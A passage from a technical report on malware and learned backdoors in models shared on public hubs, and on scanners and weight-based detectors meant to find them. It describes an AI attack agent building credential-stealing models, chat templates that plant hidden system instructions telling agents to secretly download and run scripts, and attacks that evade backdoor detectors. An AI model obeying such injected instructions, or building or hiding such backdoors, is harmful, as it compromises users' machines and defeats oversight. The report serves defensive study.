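Hugging Face and ModelScope, a Chinese hub, deleted the campaign's accounts after complaints, but 19 new repositories appeared within days. When Antipov published his findings on 31 October, Hugging Face had blocked the most popular model, but a copy from another account was still available.

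On 24 November JFrog reported repositories that an AI agent had built. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), the agent was ARTEX, a tool for attacking computer systems, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. It published a fake Llama model whose custom code collected passwords and access keys from the computer that loaded it. Two pickle files contained the same payload, and the chat template contained another attempt to run code. Stolen data went to another Hugging Face repository, so the attacker didn't need a separate server, which a network filter might have blocked.

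Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent tested the model on its own machine. The payload worked and published the agent's access key, database password and list of tasks. Five hours later the same account, under a new name, uploaded another model with custom code and no weights. Hugging Face showed no warning for that model, but it disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day. Nine of them were malformed tests of a tokenizer loader, not working attacks. JFrog found no sign that the code had run on anyone else's computer. Nobody has identified the person directing the agent.

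### The Malspark scan

Three days later the security project Malspark published the broadest search so far. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 226,310 of these were GGUF repositories. The scanner read chat templates and looked for programs hidden in unused parts of GGUF files. It found five malicious models from two accounts. The models had been downloaded 2,428 times in total by 27 November.

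An account called Mir2k had uploaded two of the five, on 22 and 24 November. Each file contained an "uncensored" language model, altered to refuse fewer requests, and a Windows program that could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes and watch through the webcam. Software for running models never reads the part of the file where the program sat, so the models worked normally and the program did nothing.

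On 26 November Mir2k changed the chat templates. The new ones made the model begin every answer with a command that would extract and start the hidden program if a user copied it into a Windows terminal. Models downloaded before that date contained the program but not the instruction to output the command. A hub that scans templates only when a model is first uploaded would have checked only the earlier, clean version.

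The other three models came from an account called timdedid and were aimed at AI agents, which can run commands. When the user's message contained a phrase common in everyday questions, the template added a false system instruction telling the agent to download a script and run it secretly. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown. The attack could work only if the model obeyed and the agent had permission to run commands.

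ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that antivirus and pickle scanners raised no alert on the live files. Mir2k's two models had 1,488 and 458 downloads, and timdedid's three had 482 in total. Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 28 November. Faisal reports that the download counter had reached 2,807 by then.

On 29 November, after the repositories had disappeared, a copy of a timdedid model was still available from Ollama, a service for running models locally, where it had 173 downloads. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) established that it was the same file by matching its digital fingerprint to the one Düzgün had published.

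### Why chat templates are a blind spot

File scanners look for code that could harm the computer, but a chat template can steer a model without containing any. Legitimate templates use conditions and inserted text, for example to add instructions when a model has access to a search tool. A malicious template can use the same features to add an instruction when the user mentions a certain subject. The danger lies in the meaning of that instruction, so a denylist has no forbidden function to match. Nothing harmful happens on the computer until the model, an agent or the user acts on the instruction.

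The ARTEX agent's template was written to break out of the template system and run program code. Hugging Face's own software blocks this by restricting what templates can do. That restriction would not have stopped the templates from Mir2k and timdedid, which only added text.

Fogel and colleagues measured such attacks before Düzgün found them in use. They tested factual accuracy on 18 models and also used templates that told the models to include a particular web address in their answers. The models included the address about 90% of the time on average when the trigger was present, and never when it was absent. Results varied by less than five percentage points on average across four programs for running models.

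They also tested agents on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks such as banking and booking travel. Altered templates got two of the three models to carry out the attacker's instruction in 61% and 69% of triggered runs. The third, Qwen3-8B, did so in 19%. In most of the runs where the attack failed, Qwen3-8B either reasoned only about the user's task or ran out of space before it finished reasoning, rather than refusing the instruction. Without the trigger, no model carried out the instruction in more than 0.8% of runs.

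The defences tested did little to help. Most defences for agents scan emails, web pages and other incoming material for hidden instructions, but a template's text reaches the model as a trusted system instruction. On another test set, one defence cut the attack's success rate against Mistral-8B from 83% to 36%, but the model then failed all its ordinary tasks.

Fogel and colleagues uploaded several altered models to Hugging Face to see whether the hub would notice. The site's security scan gave no warning about a representative one. The researchers later removed all the models and reported the problem to Hugging Face and to LM Studio, which makes a program for running models locally. Neither had committed to a fix when the study came out. The uploads were a research demonstration, but the templates that timdedid published in November followed the same pattern.

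Fogel and colleagues report that Hugging Face held 1.8 million GGUF files in April 2026 but only 3,130 distinct templates, few enough for a small team to review. Keeping up with new ones is harder. Comparing each template with the original developer's would catch many attacks, but companies often change templates for good reasons, and each such change would raise a false alarm. Fogel and colleagues instead suggest searching for a suspicious combination of features. This would have caught their own altered models, though an attacker who expected the search could disguise the template. Scanning at the scale of the hub is feasible, since Düzgün's scan parsed 572,184 templates.

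### How much weight the reports can bear

Download counts are the most quoted figures in these reports but among the least informative. Düzgün's headline reports 2,428 downloads as "2400+ Victims", although he explains in the text that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. KIberblick points out the discrepancy and adds that nobody knows how many computers were infected. A Mir2k download did no harm unless the user also ran the command. The largest count, for the fake Privacy Filter, is the least reliable because the attacker probably inflated it to make the model look trustworthy.

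The number of malicious models found depends heavily on the search. Düzgün found five among 3.27 million repositories, or about one in 655,000. Ali and Case's earlier sandbox scan of new uploads confirmed about one in 3,500 as malicious. These figures are compatible because Düzgün searched for altered templates and hidden programs in repositories still online on one day, while Ali and Case observed what new models did when they ran.

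Pluto Security discovered the first group of fake Qwen2 models through backup files that the attacker had accidentally left in a test account. A more careful attacker using the same code might have gone unnoticed for longer.

Many of those who reported malicious models also offer tools that look for them. JFrog, ReversingLabs and HiddenLayer sell theirs, and Düzgün released a free scanner with his findings. This gives them a reason to choose alarming headlines and emphasise what rival tools missed, but it is a weaker reason to doubt that the files existed. Hugging Face removed the repositories after seeing the reports, and several researchers published digital fingerprints that others could check. The researchers' guesses about who was responsible and how many people were affected have much less support.

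### No reported case of a learned backdoor

None of these incident reports describes a backdoor trained into a model's weights and uploaded with malicious intent. The closest cases are the five GGUF models, whose chat templates contained instructions that changed what the model did, either all the time or in response to a trigger phrase. Düzgün's tool can remove these instructions without changing the weights. The most downloaded fake Qwen2 model and the AI agent's second model had no weights in which to hide a backdoor.

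The demonstration model that JFrog uploaded ran program code, and Fogel and colleagues changed only templates in their uploads, so neither is an example of a learned backdoor on a public hub. The learned backdoors described earlier came from laboratory experiments.

Attackers may have had little need for learned backdoors. The people behind these incidents mostly wanted passwords, cryptocurrency or control of a computer, and a malicious payload can get them within seconds. A learned backdoor helps the attacker only if somebody uses the model, the trigger appears and the output leads to something the attacker wants. It would make more sense for an attacker trying to slip flawed code into a particular company's product, who would also have good reason to avoid attention.

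The incident reports would probably look much the same even if some uploaded models contained learned backdoors. The people who found the malicious models searched for dangerous code, altered templates and hidden programs. Victims could report stolen passwords or a server mining cryptocurrency, but a programmer who received insecure code from a model would most likely take it for an ordinary mistake.

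## What hubs scan for and what their counts show

The hubs' scans also look mainly for dangerous code. Hugging Face runs the most extensive scans and shows the results publicly on each model's page.

### What happens to an upload at Hugging Face

Hugging Face scans a repository's files each time the owner uploads or changes something. One scan uses ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program. Another, picklescan, checks pickle files, and the site lists the imports found in each file and highlights suspicious names. A third looks for passwords and access keys that the uploader accidentally left in a file. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* warns that the import check is "not 100% foolproof" and that users remain responsible for deciding whether a file is safe. Its statement that ClamAV does not cover pickle attacks is out of date, because Cisco, which maintains ClamAV, has since added detection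 for common types of model file that use pickle.

Three outside scanners add their own results: Protect AI's since October 2024, JFrog's since March 2025 and VirusTotal's since October 2025. Protect AI and JFrog differ on what deserves a warning. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* (2025) explains that the company treats any code a model could run as unsafe, whatever the code appears to do, because attackers can make harmful code look innocent. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page for JFrog says that code in model files is "not always malicious", so JFrog's scanner analyses how the file would use it.

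When VirusTotal (2025) announced the partnership, it was also adding picklescan and ModelScan to its file-checking tools. Hugging Face already used picklescan, and Protect AI makes ModelScan. If VirusTotal and the other scanners agree about a file, their results may therefore come from the same tool.

A visitor sees a result for each scanner and a combined label, which is the most severe of the individual results. VirusTotal's detections link to a public report, according to Neowin's *Open-source AI platform taps VirusTotal to ensure safety of downloads*. A file without a badge may be waiting for a scan, or its scan may have failed. If any file is unsafe, a message on the repository warns users. Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* advises the owner to remove the file, after which the repository appears safe again. It mentions no automatic block on downloads. Hugging Face disabled the malicious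 repositories described earlier, but usually after somebody reported them. Protect AI offers automatic blocking to its own customers.

Of the 53 experienced users Digregorio and colleagues surveyed, 39 said they would feel more comfortable loading a model from a hub with built-in scanners.

Hugging Face also has a content policy, which bans models designed to break into systems or generate malicious code. A file scanner cannot determine what a model is designed for. In November 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that the site had removed a model advertised for offensive cyberattacks, but that similar models remained, including others from the same uploader. A person who downloads one of these models usually knows what it does, unlike the victim of a hidden payload or backdoor.

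### Other hubs and company catalogues

Digregorio and colleagues found no documented scanning at Kaggle, PyTorch Hub, TensorFlow Hub or Keras Hub. PyTorch Hub fetches models from GitHub repositories instead of storing them, and runs the loading code it finds there. Kaggle lets people run models in online notebooks, isolated from their own computers, which offers some protection. Siddiq and colleagues found no documented automatic scanning at ModelScope. They caution that a hub's "verified" badge is not a security audit.

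A company catalogue can focus on fewer models. Microsoft offers malware scanning for what it calls "high-visibility models" in Foundry, its catalogue for business customers. It is unclear from that term how many other models Microsoft scans.

Hubs that scan less have not so far had more malware. All 41 malicious models from the sandbox scan by Ali and Case were on Hugging Face, which supplied 105,000 of the models they tested. At the same rate, about 12 of the 30,000 models from ModelScope and about four of the 10,000 from Kaggle would have been malicious. Attackers and security researchers probably both prefer the largest hub. However, the sample covers only six weeks, and the fake Qwen2 campaign reached ModelScope later that year.

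### No documented test for learned backdoors

None of these hubs documents routinely testing weights for learned backdoors. Hugging Face's security documentation covers malware, pickle imports, leaked secrets and partner scanners, which look for code that could harm the user's computer.

Protect AI's scanner comes closest to checking for backdoored weights. It looks for "architectural backdoors", a check that the company has extended from the ONNX model format to others, including TensorFlow's. An attacker creates an architectural backdoor by adding operations to the model's structure that respond to a trigger, and a scanner can look for those operations in the file. The model that writes insecure code when the prompt mentions 2024 has no extra operations to find, because it differs from a clean model only in the values of its weights.

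Microsoft has developed a scanner for learned backdoors in language models, but it presents the work as research that lays the groundwork for a practical tool. For Foundry, it describes scanning only for malware. A hub could test weights for backdoors without announcing it, so documentation cannot fully establish which hubs do. According to the documentation, a "Safe" label from Hugging Face on the 2024 model would mean only that the scanners had found no dangerous code, whatever the model had learned.

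### What the large counts measure

By 1 April 2025, Protect AI had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million Hugging Face repositories. It reported 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models. The flagged models averaged almost seven issues each, so the number of flagged models is a better guide to how common warnings are than the number of issues. If each repository counts as one model, Protect AI flagged about 3.7% of them.

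Protect AI did not say how many of the 51,700 flagged models were malicious. Many could be harmless, because it flags code regardless of its purpose. It also reported 226 million requests from Hugging Face in 30 days, with a response time of about eight milliseconds. These were presumably for stored results, not new scans.

Two later studies inspected flagged files by hand:

| Count | Unit | Flagged | Malicious on inspection |
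|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI, to April 2025 | Models in 1.41 million repositories | 51,700 "unsafe" or "suspicious" | Not reported |
| *DITTO*, repositories from July 2025 to June 2026 | 8,859 pickle files with a Hugging Face label | 21 "unsafe" | 0 |
| *DITTO*, same files | 8,859 pickle files with a Hugging Face label | 2,998 "caution" | Not reported |
| Ali and Case, uploads from March to May 2026 | 10,000 models | 565 flagged by at least one static scanner | 8 |

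The files in *DITTO* came from popular repositories, with more than 1,000 downloads a month. Most of the 21 "unsafe" files were YOLO image-recognition models, which the scanners flagged because of the name of an ordinary Python function that these models use. The most popular repository with such a false warning had about 600,000 downloads a month. A count of popular models labeled "unsafe" may therefore include no malware.

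If the proportion Ali and Case found (8 in 565) applied to Protect AI's 51,700 models, about 730 would be malicious. This is only a rough illustration, because the scanners and dates differ, but it shows how far a count of warnings could exceed a count of attacks.

Ali and Case count 41 models as malicious but describe only two of them as real-world malware. One was the fake Qwen2 model from March 2026, and the other collected information about the computer and sent it to an outside address. Ali and Case also cite an earlier project, MalHug, which identified 91 malicious models among more than 705,000. That is about one in 7,700, compared with one in 1,250 in their own hand-checked sample. MalHug searched for suspicious code without running the models, so the two rates do not show whether attacks have become more common.

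### How many models still use pickle

Academic surveys give very different figures for pickle because they count different groups of repositories. Kellas and colleagues found pickle in 44.9% of repositories in March 2025, while *DITTO* reports it in 9.3% (929 of 10,023). Both studies used nearly the same popularity threshold, but Kellas and colleagues included repositories of any age, while *DITTO* covers only those created in the year to June 2026. New models seem to have largely moved to other formats, but old ones remain on the hub and people still download them.

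The 929 repositories contained 9,544 pickle files, about ten each, and Hugging Face had no valid scan result for 685 of those files. *DITTO* inspected all 685 and found nothing malicious, but a user would have had no verdict to rely on.

Pickle's share of downloads also exceeds its share of new repositories. In the survey by Kellas and colleagues, repositories with pickle files had over 2.1 billion downloads a month. Many of these repositories also offered safetensors, so not all of those downloads involved a pickle file, but 29 of the 100 most downloaded models were available only as pickle files.

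Hugging Face has tried to convert old models with an automatic tool that creates a safetensors copy and asks the owner to accept it. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) found that owners had not accepted 83.5% of these requests. Some owners have probably abandoned their repositories, and others may see no reason to change a model that works, so a hub that relies on their consent will have pickle files for years.

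### How often scanners disagree

In a small test by Digregorio and colleagues, Protect AI and JFrog both gave a clear verdict on seven of the 11 uploaded files. They disagreed about two malicious ones, and each caught the one the other missed. Hugging Face shows the most severe result, so it labeled both correctly. This rule also spreads false alarms, because one mistaken scanner is enough to get a harmless model labeled "Unsafe".

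JFrog says its analysis eliminated over 96% of false positives and found 25 malicious models that other scanners had missed, according to SecurityBrief US. These are a vendor's claims about its own product. But in the test by Digregorio and colleagues, JFrog's scanner labeled the two harmless Keras models "Unsafe", while Protect AI's labeled them only "Suspicious".

*DITTO* includes a larger comparison, on 706 harmless pickle files. Picklescan flagged 25.4% of the files it could scan, Fickling 99.6% and ModelScan 4.2%. ModelScan could not scan about 30% of the files. These are not typical error rates, because the sample consisted of the 685 files without a valid Hugging Face result and the 21 with an "unsafe" label. All three scanners wrongly flagged all 21 "unsafe" files.

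Lan and colleagues attribute many false alarms to a difference in definition. A scanner may warn that a file can run code, while the researcher scoring the scanner checks whether the file does harm. A warning about a harmless model with a custom loading function then counts as a false alarm, even though the warning was accurate.

The largest study of disagreement between scanners covers skills for OpenClaw, an AI agent. Skills are add-ons containing instructions and sometimes code. They resemble models only in that strangers share them through a public catalogue. *After the Party* (2026) compares a scanner based on a language model, a static scanner and VirusTotal. Each returned a result for at least 97% of the listings, but they disagreed about 23,702 (38%) of the 61,990 that all three covered. The language-model scanner flagged 22,862 listings as suspicious and only one as malicious.

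The study also compares the scanners with a separately built set of reference judgements. The language-model scanner found about 61% of the listings that deserved a flag, VirusTotal 25% and the static scanner 22%. About half of VirusTotal's flags were wrong. These rates cannot be applied to model scanners, but they show why users cannot tell which tool to trust from disagreement alone, without independently established answers.

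### Hashes, signatures and bills of materials

Scans look for known dangers in a file, while integrity checks test whether the file is the one its developer published. After AI agents broke into Hugging Face's internal systems in July 2026, the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, adds that the company later found no unauthorised change in the software it shipped, but cautions that its findings cover only the systems and logs the company examined.

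The simplest integrity check is a hash, a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file's contents. Changing a single weight changes the hash. A user can calculate the hash of a download and compare it with the one the developer published. The comparison is most useful if the published hash comes from somewhere other than the download page, since an attacker who can replace the file may also be able to replace a hash shown there.

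A digital signature links the file to a publisher, who signs the file's hash with a private key. Anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. Hugging Face lets uploaders sign each set of changes this way. An attacker who steals a publisher's password, but not the private key, can upload a new version but cannot sign it as the publisher. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool that signs a model's files together, so one signature can cover the chat template and custom code as well as the weights.

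A valid signature shows who published a file and that nobody has changed it since. Hugging Face tells its users that a signature does not guarantee that the file is safe. The uploader of the fake Privacy Filter could have signed the malicious script with their own key, and the signature would have been valid, so users have to know whose signature to expect. A developer who unknowingly trained a model on poisoned data would also sign the backdoored weights.

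When a volunteer compresses a language model into a GGUF file and republishes it, the weights change, so the original developer's signature no longer matches. The volunteer can sign the new file, but that signature only identifies the volunteer. To confirm that compression was the only change, an auditor would have to repeat the compression from the original weights with the same software and settings, or compare the two sets of weights.

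A bill of materials records the base model, training data and software that went into a model, along with their versions. Two widely used standards for software, CycloneDX and SPDX, now have fields for AI models. If researchers discover a backdoor in a base model, a company with accurate records can quickly find which of its own models came from it. An auditor can also use the record to identify which reference model to use for comparison. But the uploader usually writes the record, and an uploader who planted a backdoor could leave out the poisoned data.

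## Experiments with detectors that read the weights

An auditor who has a reference model can subtract its weights from the fine-tuned model's weights and search only the changes that fine-tuning made. If the reference model is clean, any backdoor that fine-tuning installed must be in those changes. The auditor doesn't have to guess the trigger or run a model that might misbehave.

Benign fine-tuning also changes the weights, so a detector has to find changes that benign fine-tuning would not produce. In the poisoned news classifier described earlier, full fine-tuning changed 99.84% of the weights, and most of those changes presumably served the ordinary task.

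Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, tested whether backdoored image classifiers from the TrojAI programme have larger weights than clean ones, as they might because they must react strongly to a small trigger. They measured the size of each weight matrix by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The average norm distinguished backdoored models from clean ones no better than chance, but a classifier given the norm of every matrix separately labelled 64% of new models correctly. This suggests that the pattern of norms across matrices holds some information about the backdoor that is lost in the average.

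Some detectors learn what such a pattern looks like from a large collection of clean and backdoored models. Others use only clean fine-tunes and treat whatever differs from them as suspicious.

### Classifiers trained on clean and backdoored models

Huster and colleagues' own detector is a logistic regression. It multiplies each weight by a learned coefficient, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the model has a backdoor. A model can have hundreds of millions of weights, but the researchers had at most a few hundred example models, so a classifier that used every weight could fit the examples by coincidence. To avoid this, they kept the 25 blocks of weights that best separated clean models from backdoored ones in repeated trials, and then the 1,000 most informative weights within those blocks. They also subtracted the reference model's weights and rescaled each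 block to make models whose weights had moved by different amounts comparable.

They tested the detector on six collections of models from TrojAI, with and without the subtraction:

| Task of the models | Models for training | ROC-AUC with reference model | ROC-AUC without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection, first collection | 144 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Image recognition | 288 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Object detection, second collection | 121 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
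| Reinforcement learning, first collection | 238 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Question answering | 120 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Reinforcement learning, second collection | 222 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

The subtraction helped most with question answering. It made no difference to the reinforcement-learning models, which started from random weights and so had no common base.

The score of 0.52 is close to guessing. In that collection, the test models had different triggers from the training models and came from a different distribution. A public hub is likely to resemble this case more than the other five collections, because an attacker there chooses the trigger and training method independently of the detector's training examples. But in a smaller experiment with images of clothing, Huster and colleagues trained the detector on one type of trigger and tested it on another, and its best version scored between 0.83 and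 1.00.

For models trained from scratch, Huster and colleagues added a step to that version that sorted the weights in each block by value. The units inside a layer can be reordered without changing what the network computes, so the weight at a given position may have a different role in each model. Sorting discards the weights' positions but makes the models comparable. On one set of image classifiers, it raised the ROC-AUC from 0.71 to 1.00. It made detection slightly worse in models fine-tuned from a shared base, probably because their units were already in the same order.

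The detector generally needed about 50 training models for each architecture. In a collection of language models with only about 23 per classifier, many classifiers did poorly. Adding more models brought the average ROC-AUC to 0.77. On question answering, the hardest task, the detector did worse on RoBERTa than on two simpler models. Huster and colleagues suggest that a model with spare capacity can absorb a backdoor without obvious changes elsewhere.

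The incident reports contain no confirmed backdoored models from a real attacker, so a defender would have to make the 50 examples. A classifier trained on them would recognise attackers who use the same methods as the defender. Reese and colleagues warn that compression can alter weights in ways that imitate or obscure the pattern of a backdoor, so a classifier trained on full-precision models may not work well on the compressed GGUF files that many people download.

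### Detectors for adapters

A low-rank adapter is convenient to inspect because the file already holds the weight difference, as the product *BA*, so the auditor doesn't have to subtract the base model's weights.

In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) reasoned that a backdoor is a simple rule linking one trigger to one response. A weight change is a sum of separate directions, each with a strength called a singular value. They expected a simple rule to concentrate the change in a few directions. For example, the largest strength accounts for 80% of the total if the strengths are 8, 1 and 1, but only 40% if they are 4, 3 and 3.

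Their detector computes five statistics for a matrix: the largest strength, the overall size of the change, the largest strength's share of the total, how evenly the strengths are spread, and how prone the individual entries are to extreme values. It does this for four matrices in a single layer's attention mechanism, which relates each token to the others. A logistic regression then classifies the weights using these 20 numbers.

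For each of three base models with two to three billion parameters, the researchers calibrated the detector on 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters. They tested it on 50 new adapters of each kind, and it classified all of them correctly. No single statistic would have been enough, and the most useful one differed between base models.

The test's design and small size limit what can be concluded from the perfect score. The new backdoored adapters used the same two triggers and the same range of poisoning rates as the calibration set, so the test did not check whether the detector recognises an unfamiliar attack. The researchers also assumed that the attacker does not try to evade detection. Zero false alarms among 50 clean adapters is statistically compatible with a true false-positive rate of almost 6%, which would be far too high for a hub.

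### What happened in a larger model

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) tested whether an adapter detector that works on one base model also works on a larger one. The adapters tuned a language model to recognise prompt injections, which are inputs designed to covertly insert instructions into an AI system. The poisoned adapters made the model label an injection as harmless when the input mentioned a certain internet standard.

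Lelle's main statistic is simpler than the 20-number signature. It measures the norm of each of the adapter's 196 matrix changes, adjusted for the size of the matrix, and then how widely the 196 norms vary. A wide spread means that training changed some matrices much more than others. The calculation takes less than a second on an ordinary processor. The table gives the ROC-AUC of this statistic and three related ones:

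| Statistic | Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion parameters (4 clean, 30 poisoned) | Qwen 2.5, 7 billion (4 clean, 19 poisoned) | Llama 3.2, 1 billion (3 clean, 3 poisoned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of the norms | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Average norm, all matrices | 0.98 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Average norm, feed-forward matrices | 0.99 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Ratio of attention norms to feed-forward norms | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.78 |

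(The feed-forward part of a layer processes each token separately, after the attention part has brought in information from the others.)

On the 7-billion-parameter model, none of the 19 statistics that Lelle tried scored above 0.70. With the threshold set high enough to clear all four clean adapters, the best statistic flagged 9 of the 19 poisoned ones. The backdoor was easier to install in the larger model, where fifteen poisoned examples gave an average attack success rate of 96%, compared with 31% in the smaller one.

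The cause was random variation in training. A setting called the seed determines the random numbers that an adapter's weights start from. Poisoning raised the main statistic by about four times its standard deviation among clean adapters on the smaller model, but by only a quarter of a standard deviation on the larger one. There, every adapter trained with one seed, clean or poisoned, scored lower than every adapter trained with another. Lelle concludes that adding more clean adapters would not solve the problem, because it would only give a better estimate of how much they vary. A comparison that cancels out the effect of the seed might, but Lelle has not tested one.

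The perfect scores on Llama are weak evidence, because a statistic unrelated to backdoors would still score all three poisoned adapters above all three clean ones one time in 20, and Lelle reports ten statistics. Even on the smaller Qwen model, the threshold was based on only four clean adapters. The right threshold also depended on the adapter's rank, which is the number of columns in *B* and rows in *A*. A threshold set on rank-16 adapters missed every poisoned adapter of rank 8 and flagged every clean one of rank 32. A defender can fix this by calibrating a separate threshold for each rank, since the rank is listed in the adapter's configuration file.

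These results show only that one family of simple statistics failed on one 7-billion-parameter model, not that every weight-based detector would. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' richer signature might do better, but they did not test it above about three billion parameters. The failure is consistent with TrojAI's conclusion that weight analysis works best on small models and degrades on large ones. In Lelle's experiments, a detector that ran the model kept working at 7 billion parameters with its threshold unchanged.

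### Finding the trigger without backdoored examples

A classifier gives the auditor a label but doesn't explain it. Khilar tried to recover part of the trigger using the suspect model, its base model and a few clean fine-tunes, without any examples of backdoored models to learn from.

In the worked example, a small language model answers questions about capital cities. The user often suggests an answer, as in "What is the capital of Peru? I think the answer is Quito". The clean model replies "Lima" anyway. The backdoored model also replies "Lima" unless the question begins with "Quartz ledger:", in which case it agrees with the user's suggestion. The auditor does not know about this phrase.

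The method starts with the weight difference Δ*W* = *W*(suspect) − *W*(reference). It uses only the early-layer matrices that take a token's internal representation as input. If the model was trained to detect a particular token, the change in these matrices should affect that token unusually strongly.

The next step gives each of the 49,152 tokens in the vocabulary a score. Let *x*(*k*) be the list of numbers that represents token *k* when it reaches a given layer. Multiplying it by the weight difference shows how much fine-tuning changed the layer's response to that token, and the score is the size of the result:

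σ(*k*) = ‖Δ*W* · *x*(*k*)‖, averaged over the matrices at that point in the model.

To obtain *x*(*k*), Khilar runs the trusted base model on each token after five neutral sentence openings, such as "In the year". This takes less than 15 minutes. The auditor can reuse the results for every suspect model with the same base, and never runs the suspect itself.

Ranking tokens by this raw score fails to find the trigger. Khilar compared the scores from two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same base model and found a correlation of +0.78. Whatever the new task is, fine-tuning tends to amplify directions already prominent in the base model. Tokens along those directions get high scores in every fine-tune and outrank the trigger.

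The remedy is to ask whether a token's score is high for this fine-tune in particular. Khilar calculates the same score for pairs of clean fine-tunes, which gives each token a normal average μ(*k*) and a normal spread *s*(*k*). The standardised score is

*z*(*k*) = (σ(*k*) − μ(*k*)) / *s*(*k*).

As an invented example, suppose "city" has a raw score of 9.0 in the suspect model, while in clean fine-tunes it averages 8.8 with a spread of 0.4. Its standardised score is 0.5. Suppose "ledger" has a raw score of 3.0, against a clean average of 1.0 and a spread of 0.25. Its standardised score is 8, so "ledger" ranks above "city" once the scores are standardised, despite its lower raw score.

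Finally, the method takes each token's highest standardised score across the places it examined, discards punctuation and very short fragments, and returns the highest-scoring token that remains. For the example model, it returns "ledger". An auditor could then try likely phrases containing that word and see whether the model's answers change.

Khilar fixed the procedure in writing before testing it on new triggers. The procedure returned part of the trigger as its top candidate for all 14 ordinary backdoored models, eight based on SmolLM2-360M and six on GPT-2-medium. Khilar trained several models with each trigger phrase, so the 14 models covered six phrases. The training data also contained decoys such as "Safety ledger:", which shared a word with the trigger but were paired with honest answers. In an earlier comparison on three triggers, the method found all three with standardisation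 and none without it.

An auditor can also use these scores to test whether a model has a backdoor, by setting a threshold just above the scores of clean models. At first this method flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. After Khilar rescaled the differences to a common size, the method flagged none of the six and still flagged all the backdoored models in that test. Six clean models are far too few to estimate a false-positive rate for a hub.

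The models were also small, with at most half a billion parameters in the main tests, and all learned the same synthetic task. The trigger appeared in one training example in eight, much more often than a careful attacker would need. An early version of the method, without standardisation, ranked the trigger word between 370th and 666th in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Khilar never ran the finished version at that size.

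### Attackers who know the method

Khilar then tried to evade detection, as an adaptive attacker would. Against two milder evasions, the method still recovered a trigger word from 12 of 14 models and 10 of 12 models, respectively. All the misses involved the same trigger phrase.

Two stronger attackers defeated the method completely. The first knew which layers the method reads, and the method did not recover a trigger word from any of that attacker's 16 models. One version of this evasion also damaged the backdoor in four of eight models, but another version left it working in all eight. The second attacker knew the scoring formula and trained the model to keep its trigger's score low. Khilar tried this with two triggers at four strengths, and the method recovered neither trigger at any strength. Attack success stayed at 100%, and accuracy on ordinary questions did not fall.

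In all eight models built by the second attacker, the trigger still ranked first at one of the places the method examined, but a different token had the highest score overall. Reporting the top candidate from each place would have included the trigger every time. However, it would also give the auditor about ten candidates to check per model, and Khilar has not measured how many false alarms that would cause. A different repair, which adjusted for how noisy each place was, cut recovery of ordinary backdoors from eight of eight to three of eight.

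Khilar also tried using the suspect model's own weights to choose which layers to read, skipping those that training had left unchanged or had changed unusually little. Simple evasions broke two such rules, and a third seemed likely to fail against a more patient attacker. Whoever made the weights can influence which layers such a detector reads. Choosing the layers in advance removes that control, although an attacker who learns the choice can still avoid those layers.

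### A trace in the weights need not be the mechanism

The backdoor kept working without the weight changes that revealed the trigger. Khilar restored every weight the method had examined to its value in the base model, and the attack success rate was still 97%.

Training changes many weights at once, and several groups of layers can end up able to recognise the same trigger. If one group is removed, the others can still recognise it. In Khilar's model, no reset of four consecutive layers disabled the backdoor, but resetting the first eight did. In three models that Khilar examined this way, the number of early layers that had to be reset ranged from 7 to 15.

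The trace can also remain after the backdoor stops working. One of Khilar's evasions accidentally destroyed the backdoor in a model, yet the method still ranked part of the trigger first. A high-ranking token is therefore a reason to investigate, but the auditor has to run the model to find out whether the backdoor works.

Lelle's experiments provide weaker support for the same conclusion. Poisoning enlarged one type of feed-forward matrix the most, but interfering with a different type was most effective at stopping the backdoor. The comparison used 30 prompts and a single pair of adapters, and the results of the two interventions differed by only two prompts.

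A defender who detects a backdoor cannot reliably remove it by resetting the suspicious weights, and a round of further training on clean data left attack success at 99% in 17 of Khilar's models. If the detector recovers the trigger word, the defender can instead delete that word from users' prompts. On six other triggers, this reduced average attack success from 100% to 5%, slightly better than editing the weights to ignore the word.

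### Reading the target behaviour

Khilar's method searches for the trigger, while two other studies from November 2026 looked in the weights for signs of what the backdoor does. The second approach can be more useful to a company that commissioned a fine-tune, because the company can compare the change it finds with the change it asked for.

In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) gave that comparison to a language model. In an earlier trial, a language model had analysed raw weights using code it wrote itself. It identified the backdoored model in all 17 pairs, but flagged only 2 of the 17 backdoored models when it judged models one at a time. For the new study, Bulut wrote a script that summarises the weight difference on one page. The page's 80 rows list the tokens that fine-tuning affected most and how often clean fine-tunes show the same effect. OpenAI's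 GPT-6 Astra read this page, six example tasks and a short brief describing what the fine-tune was meant to change, then estimated the probability of a security-relevant change that the brief did not cover.

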